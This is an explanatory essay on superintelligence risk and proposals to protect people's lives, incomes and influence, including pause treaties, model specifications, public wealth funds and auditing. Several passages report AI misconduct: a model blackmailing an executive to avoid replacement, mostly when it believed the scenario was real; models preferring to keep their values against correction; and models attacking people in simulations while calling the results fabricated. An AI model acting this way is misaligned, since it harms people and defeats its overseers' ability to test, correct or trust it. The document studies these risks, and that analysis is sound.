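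An AI model may behave very differently when it believes it is being tested. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A superintelligence would presumably recognise almost any test. It would also know that no test could give it real power over everyone, so its good behaviour before it had that power would be weak evidence of how it would use it.

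An AI's goals might also change as it thought about them. If its preferences conflict, as Ajayi and colleagues found in current models, it might settle the conflicts by dropping some preferences, possibly including its concern for people. Greenblatt expects most AIs to give up strange, specific desires about humans on reflection, but they might give up a specific fondness for humans too. Reflection could also make an AI care more about people, as thinking about slavery or cruelty to animals has led some people to oppose them.

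Some evidence suggests that models prefer to keep their current values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This preference would help people if the AI already cared about them, and would make mistakes harder to correct if it didn't. However, the models only compared descriptions of such futures, so the result doesn't show that they would resist an actual change.

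A superintelligence may also come many generations after today's models. If AI systems design their successors and judge them mainly by results, each generation could learn less from human writing than the last, much as in Byrnes's sealed box. But the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 shows that successors can behave better than their predecessors, at least while human developers decide which behaviour to correct.

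### Three ways of caring about people

An AI could care whether people exist, whether they are comfortable, or whether they live as they choose, and people's lives would be very different in each case.

An AI that cared only that people existed could keep a few thousand of them in shelters, or store everyone as digital copies and run only a few, much as a seed bank preserves a kind of wheat without growing it. Most people now alive might die. The survivors could be cold, bored and frightened, because their misery wouldn't conflict with anything the AI wanted.

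If the AI cared only about people's comfort, they would have good food, warm homes and excellent medicine, but it would have no reason to let them do anything that made them less comfortable. It might forbid mountaineering, break up unhappy marriages or sedate people who were grieving. The woman in the comfortable flat who can't move away or complain lives under such an AI or ruler. A ruthless version might drug everyone, as in Byrnes's example.

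An AI that wanted people to live as they chose would let them keep their homes, religions and bad habits. Most people would choose comfort, so they would probably live well if the AI also gave them enough resources. Some would live badly because of their own choices, such as refusing treatment for a curable disease. The AI would still have to settle disputes, such as between a neighbour who wants silence and one who wants to play the drums. Sparrow would say that even this AI dominated people.

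Most of the experiments concern the first two kinds of caring. The exchange rates between lives show how much a model values people's existence, and comparisons of its own wellbeing with a person's show how much it values their comfort. There is less evidence about the third kind. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tended to disfavour outcomes in which an AI gains power through force. This is mildly encouraging, but Mythos 5 attacked someone who had never agreed to take part in the exercise.

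### Whether concern would extend to people as they are

Even an AI with sincere moral concern might not put living humans first. People usually justify putting themselves ahead of animals by citing human intelligence, creativity or richness of experience. A superintelligence could create beings that had more of all these and suffered less. If it applied the same standard, it would rank these beings above people, much as people now rank themselves above chickens. It might then consider it wrong to leave Earth to humans, or even to delay replacing them.

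One reply is that every being above a certain level of intelligence or feeling should count equally. But the AI might then fill the world with minds just above that level. If each mind ran on one watt, the power a human body uses could support about 100 of them.

Another reply is that helping those who already exist matters more than creating new beings. This gives the AI a reason not to kill anyone, but a weaker reason to devote land and energy to people for ever. Once the new beings exist, this principle also no longer favours people over them.

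Ordinary tests might not reveal this problem. An AI with such views could give sensible answers about hospital budgets or whether to save a child before a dog, because those questions don't involve a being it ranks above humans. GPT-4o has favored the wellbeing of other AI systems over that of some people, which is a small sign that models don't always put humans first.

However, people mostly care about each other out of attachment, not by ranking. Parents don't love their children for being the most intelligent, and they wouldn't swap them for better ones. Human writing is full of this kind of attachment, so an AI might learn it along with more impartial principles. An AI attached to people in this way would be much safer for them, though it might not be safer for digital minds.

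## What has been proposed to prevent bad living conditions

Nobody can yet count on an AI caring about people, so most proposals would protect them in other ways. Some would, for now, stop anyone from building superintelligence. Others aim to protect people's lives, incomes or political influence once it exists, but a measure that protects one of these may not protect the other two.

### Waiting before building it

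The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has collected more than 71,000 signatures. The first people to sign included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates (Hardin 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

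The first condition mainly protects people from misaligned AI. It gives them little protection from a dictator, who could have a superintelligence that was safe and controllable. Only the second condition would let the public ask who would own and direct a superintelligence.

The statement doesn't include a way to enforce a ban, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty that does. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone can use to train an AI model. Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

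The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000. At half their advertised speed, they perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would pass the lower limit in about two weeks but take four years to reach the upper one. A secret project would therefore need far more chips, and inspectors could look for them through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

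Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research. That would be harder to check, because new ideas can't be detected from electricity use. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up useful AI and the American lead. They also accept that it creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they see a greater risk of it on the current course. They say the political will for the plan doesn't yet exist.

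Political support for slowing down grew in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Eleven days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The article gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

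President Trump opposed any such limits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling the United Nations that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. *Pacing the Frontier*, now backed by 1,386 employees, stops short of a ban and calls for the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, so that governments could use them if necessary.

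Most critics of a pause argue that China would catch up. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The critics are probably right if only one country pauses, which is why the treaty starts with two countries and the Sanders bill would require the government to seek international agreements.

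Deciding what to ban is also difficult. The bill covers systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Congress could narrow the list, but nobody knows which abilities will lead to superintelligence, so a narrower ban might fail to cover it.

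Some people also doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for rules that favour them. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety measures. These doubts are a reason to let someone else write the rules, but the danger could still be real.

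### Writing concern for people into AI

Developers could use a pause to make AI systems care about people. So far they have mostly written public documents, called specifications, that describe how their models should behave, and trained the models to follow them.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its specification for how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For example, a model might point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to the user. This value comes close to the aim of letting people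 live as they choose.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that an earlier version had a section on loving humanity, which OpenAI removed as part of what it called style guidance. He thinks this was a mistake. But OpenAI has a reason to be wary of models with large ambitions for humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The revised specification warns that a model which privately decided "what future society should choose" would be replacing people's judgement with its own.

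That makes sense as long as people are giving the instructions. But if an AI escaped their control, it would already have stopped following human intent, and people would need it to still have some concern for them. Greenblatt estimates that whether people survive a takeover depends mostly on such remaining concern. Anthropic relies more on character. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude describes the kind of agent the company hopes Claude will be, and Mowshowitz thinks the gap between the two approaches has widened.

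Either document helps only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI had been publishing specifications for about two years when GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks in many of AISI's simulations, often after stating that its results were fabricated. The new version addresses this excuse with a rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Running the same simulations on models trained with the new rule would fairly test how much a written rule can change their behavior.

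### Sharing income and ownership

Even a well-behaved AI could leave people without wages. OpenAI proposed several remedies in a policy paper released on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The main one is a public wealth fund, which Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* says would give every citizen a stake in AI, including people who own no shares. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in them and in other businesses, according to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week*.

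OpenAI calls the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "early and exploratory." By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to support with research grants of up to $100,000. Anthropic published its own list of options in October 2025 and reserved public stakes in AI for the scenarios in which AI disrupts the economy fastest. In June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to create a fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. None of these proposals has yet provided anyone with an income.

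How much a fund could pay depends on its size *F*, the fraction *p* it pays out each year and the number of people *N*:

payment per person = *F* × *p* / *N*

Suppose the United States started a fund with $5 trillion, made up of half the stock of companies together worth $10 trillion. If it paid out 3% a year, the share Norway aims to spend from its own fund, each of 340 million Americans would get about $440 a year. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion for fewer than six million people, so the same 3% comes to roughly $11,000 each. To pay every American $20,000 a year at this rate, a fund would need about $227 trillion, more than all the wealth American households now own.

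The fund could get there if AI made capital much more profitable. If it earned 20% a year after inflation, paid out 3% and reinvested the rest, it would grow by 17% a year:

| Years after the start | Size of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 trillion | $440 |
| 5 | $11 trillion | $970 |
| 10 | $24 trillion | $2,100 |
| 20 | $116 trillion | $10,200 |
| 25 | $253 trillion | $22,400 |

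Someone who lost their job in the fifth year would therefore get less than $1,000 a year from the fund. Paying out the whole 20% from the start would give everyone about $2,900 a year, but the fund would then never grow. So a fund meant for a world without wages would have to exist long before wages collapsed. Until it was large enough, people would depend on taxes, and economists disagree about who would end up bearing a tax on capital.

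A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Researchers have tried smaller versions of it. In the largest American trial, which Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. On average they worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. They felt less stressed in the first year, but this effect faded. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They worked slightly more than other unemployed people and were more satisfied with their lives. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised whole villages about $22 a month per adult for 12 years. After two years, people there weren't working less overall and had started more businesses.

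These results answer the common worry that people would stop working, but that worry matters much less once machines can do the work. The results are weaker evidence about life after superintelligence, because most participants could still earn money and someone outside the trial funded the payments. A trial also can't show whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed.

Altman has suggested giving people computing power instead of cash. In 2024 he described a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a powerful model's computing time to use, sell or give away. A share could be worth a lot if computing became the scarcest thing in the economy, as Salib and Goldstein think it might. But people would have to sell it to pay for food and rent, and its price could fall as companies built more data centres. They would also need the company that runs the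 computers to honour their claim.

A national fund would normally pay only that country's citizens. The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, could also provide money to people in other countries. AI companies would sign a binding promise, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A threshold of 1% of world output would now be about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. If a company made $5 trillion in profit in a year and had pledged half of the excess, it would give away $1.9 trillion, or about $230 for every person on Earth.

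The promise is easy to make because a company will probably never have to keep it. If the company does succeed, the promise could be hard to enforce, since the company would have enormous profits to protect and perhaps more power than the courts. OpenAI changed a similar promise before it came into effect. From 2019 it capped what investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead, which may turn out to be worth more or less than the old promise.

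### Stopping a small group from seizing power

A fund depends on the government that runs it, so some proposals try to make coups harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI systems should refuse to take part in one, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity, and the 2026 revision kept these prohibitions.

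An AI system meant to refuse unlawful orders would have difficulty identifying them, because people who seize power usually claim to be acting legally. Had an AI system been running the army's transport when South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, it would have had to decide within minutes whether the decree was valid. If it obeyed any order that looked official, it would have carried the troops to parliament, but a system quick to refuse might also disobey an elected government in a real emergency. Whoever controls the system's training could also train it beforehand not to refuse.

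Outside auditors could look for such tampering. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but a president or an intelligence agency might try harder to hide a goal than the researchers did.

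Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that leading AI companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. To find hidden loyalties, the auditors would need the kind of access the three successful teams had, and they would have to be willing to report that a model secretly served the head of the company paying them.

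A coup would also be harder if the plotters weren't the only people with strong AI. Courts, legislators and journalists could use their own systems to spot a plot or challenge a false legal argument. OpenAI argues in a policy paper that access to AI should be as basic to economic life as literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. But if everyone has access, so do people who want help making a virus. Access to the same model also wouldn't make people equally powerful, since a ministry could run a million copies of it and a citizen only one. Giving the strongest systems only to several independent institutions would avoid much of the virus risk, but most people would then have to trust those institutions.

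### Keeping people's influence

None of these safeguards would stop people from losing influence slowly, because no one would be giving an unlawful order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that societies start by measuring the loss. Statistics offices could record AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of companies' major decisions they make. Other signs would be how much popular writing and music people still produce, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

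A fall in one of these measures would be a warning, but it wouldn't show what to do. Some of the measures are also ambiguous. For example, an AI that makes most of a company's decisions might carry out the owners' wishes more faithfully than the old managers did. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' right to own assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important work. But each limit means forgoing something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more companies gain by getting around the limit. A hospital required to keep a human surgeon in charge might keep one who approves whatever the machine recommends. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly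 stopgaps.

Longer-term proposals aim to make people better at steering society. A person might have an AI delegate that followed every planning dispute and budget debate on their behalf, much faster than they could. Conditional prediction markets might help people predict the effects of a decision. For example, traders could bet on what average incomes will be in 2040 if a tax passes and, separately, if it doesn't. Bets on the case that doesn't happen would be cancelled. A large difference between the two prices would suggest that the tax would affect incomes. But wealthy traders or AI systems might distort the prices, and a delegate is useful only if it keeps acting in the person's interests and officials have to listen to it.

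Little of this exists yet except research, such as Sharma and colleagues' measurements of how users depend on Claude. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They add that nobody has a compelling picture of a society where highly capable AI is everywhere and people still have real influence, so it is hard to know what a plan should aim for.

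### Where the measures fail or conflict

Most of these measures need somebody to enforce them, and in an uncontrolled transition that somebody may be missing:

| Measure | If AI systems seize power | If competition slowly pushes people aside |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or ban | Too late, unless it prevented the takeover | Works while the main rivals comply |
| Concern for people built into AI | Perhaps the only protection left | Helps little if less caring AI wins customers |
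| Public fund or windfall clause | Fails unless the AI respects human claims | Pays for as long as the state or company honours it |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Fails if the AI no longer follows human law | Has little to refuse |
| Measuring and limiting AI's role | Fails | Gives warning, but rivals have reason to evade the limits |

Some of the measures would also conflict with each other. The treaty would have governments monitor nearly all large collections of chips. Ordinary people could still use existing AI, but a would-be dictator would know exactly where the computing power was. If a public fund made every family's income depend on AI companies' profits, voters would have a reason to oppose a pause or costly safety rules. Payments from the state would also make people more dependent on it, which is one of Kulveit and colleagues' worries. Their proposal to restrict AI ownership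 of assets conflicts with the property rights that Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems to keep the peace.

The hardest conflict is between making an AI obedient and letting it refuse. An AI that always accepts human correction is safer if its values are wrong, but a corrupt leader could retrain it to help with a coup. An AI that resists correction might stop the leader, but it might also resist developers trying to fix it. Anthropic tries to avoid this choice in its constitution for Claude, which allows Claude to object openly and decline to help, but not to deceive its overseers or fight being shut down or retrained. An AI that behaved this way would slow a coup down, because the plotters would have to retrain it or find another. Stopping the coup would then depend on someone outside the plot noticing the retraining while they still had the power to stop it.
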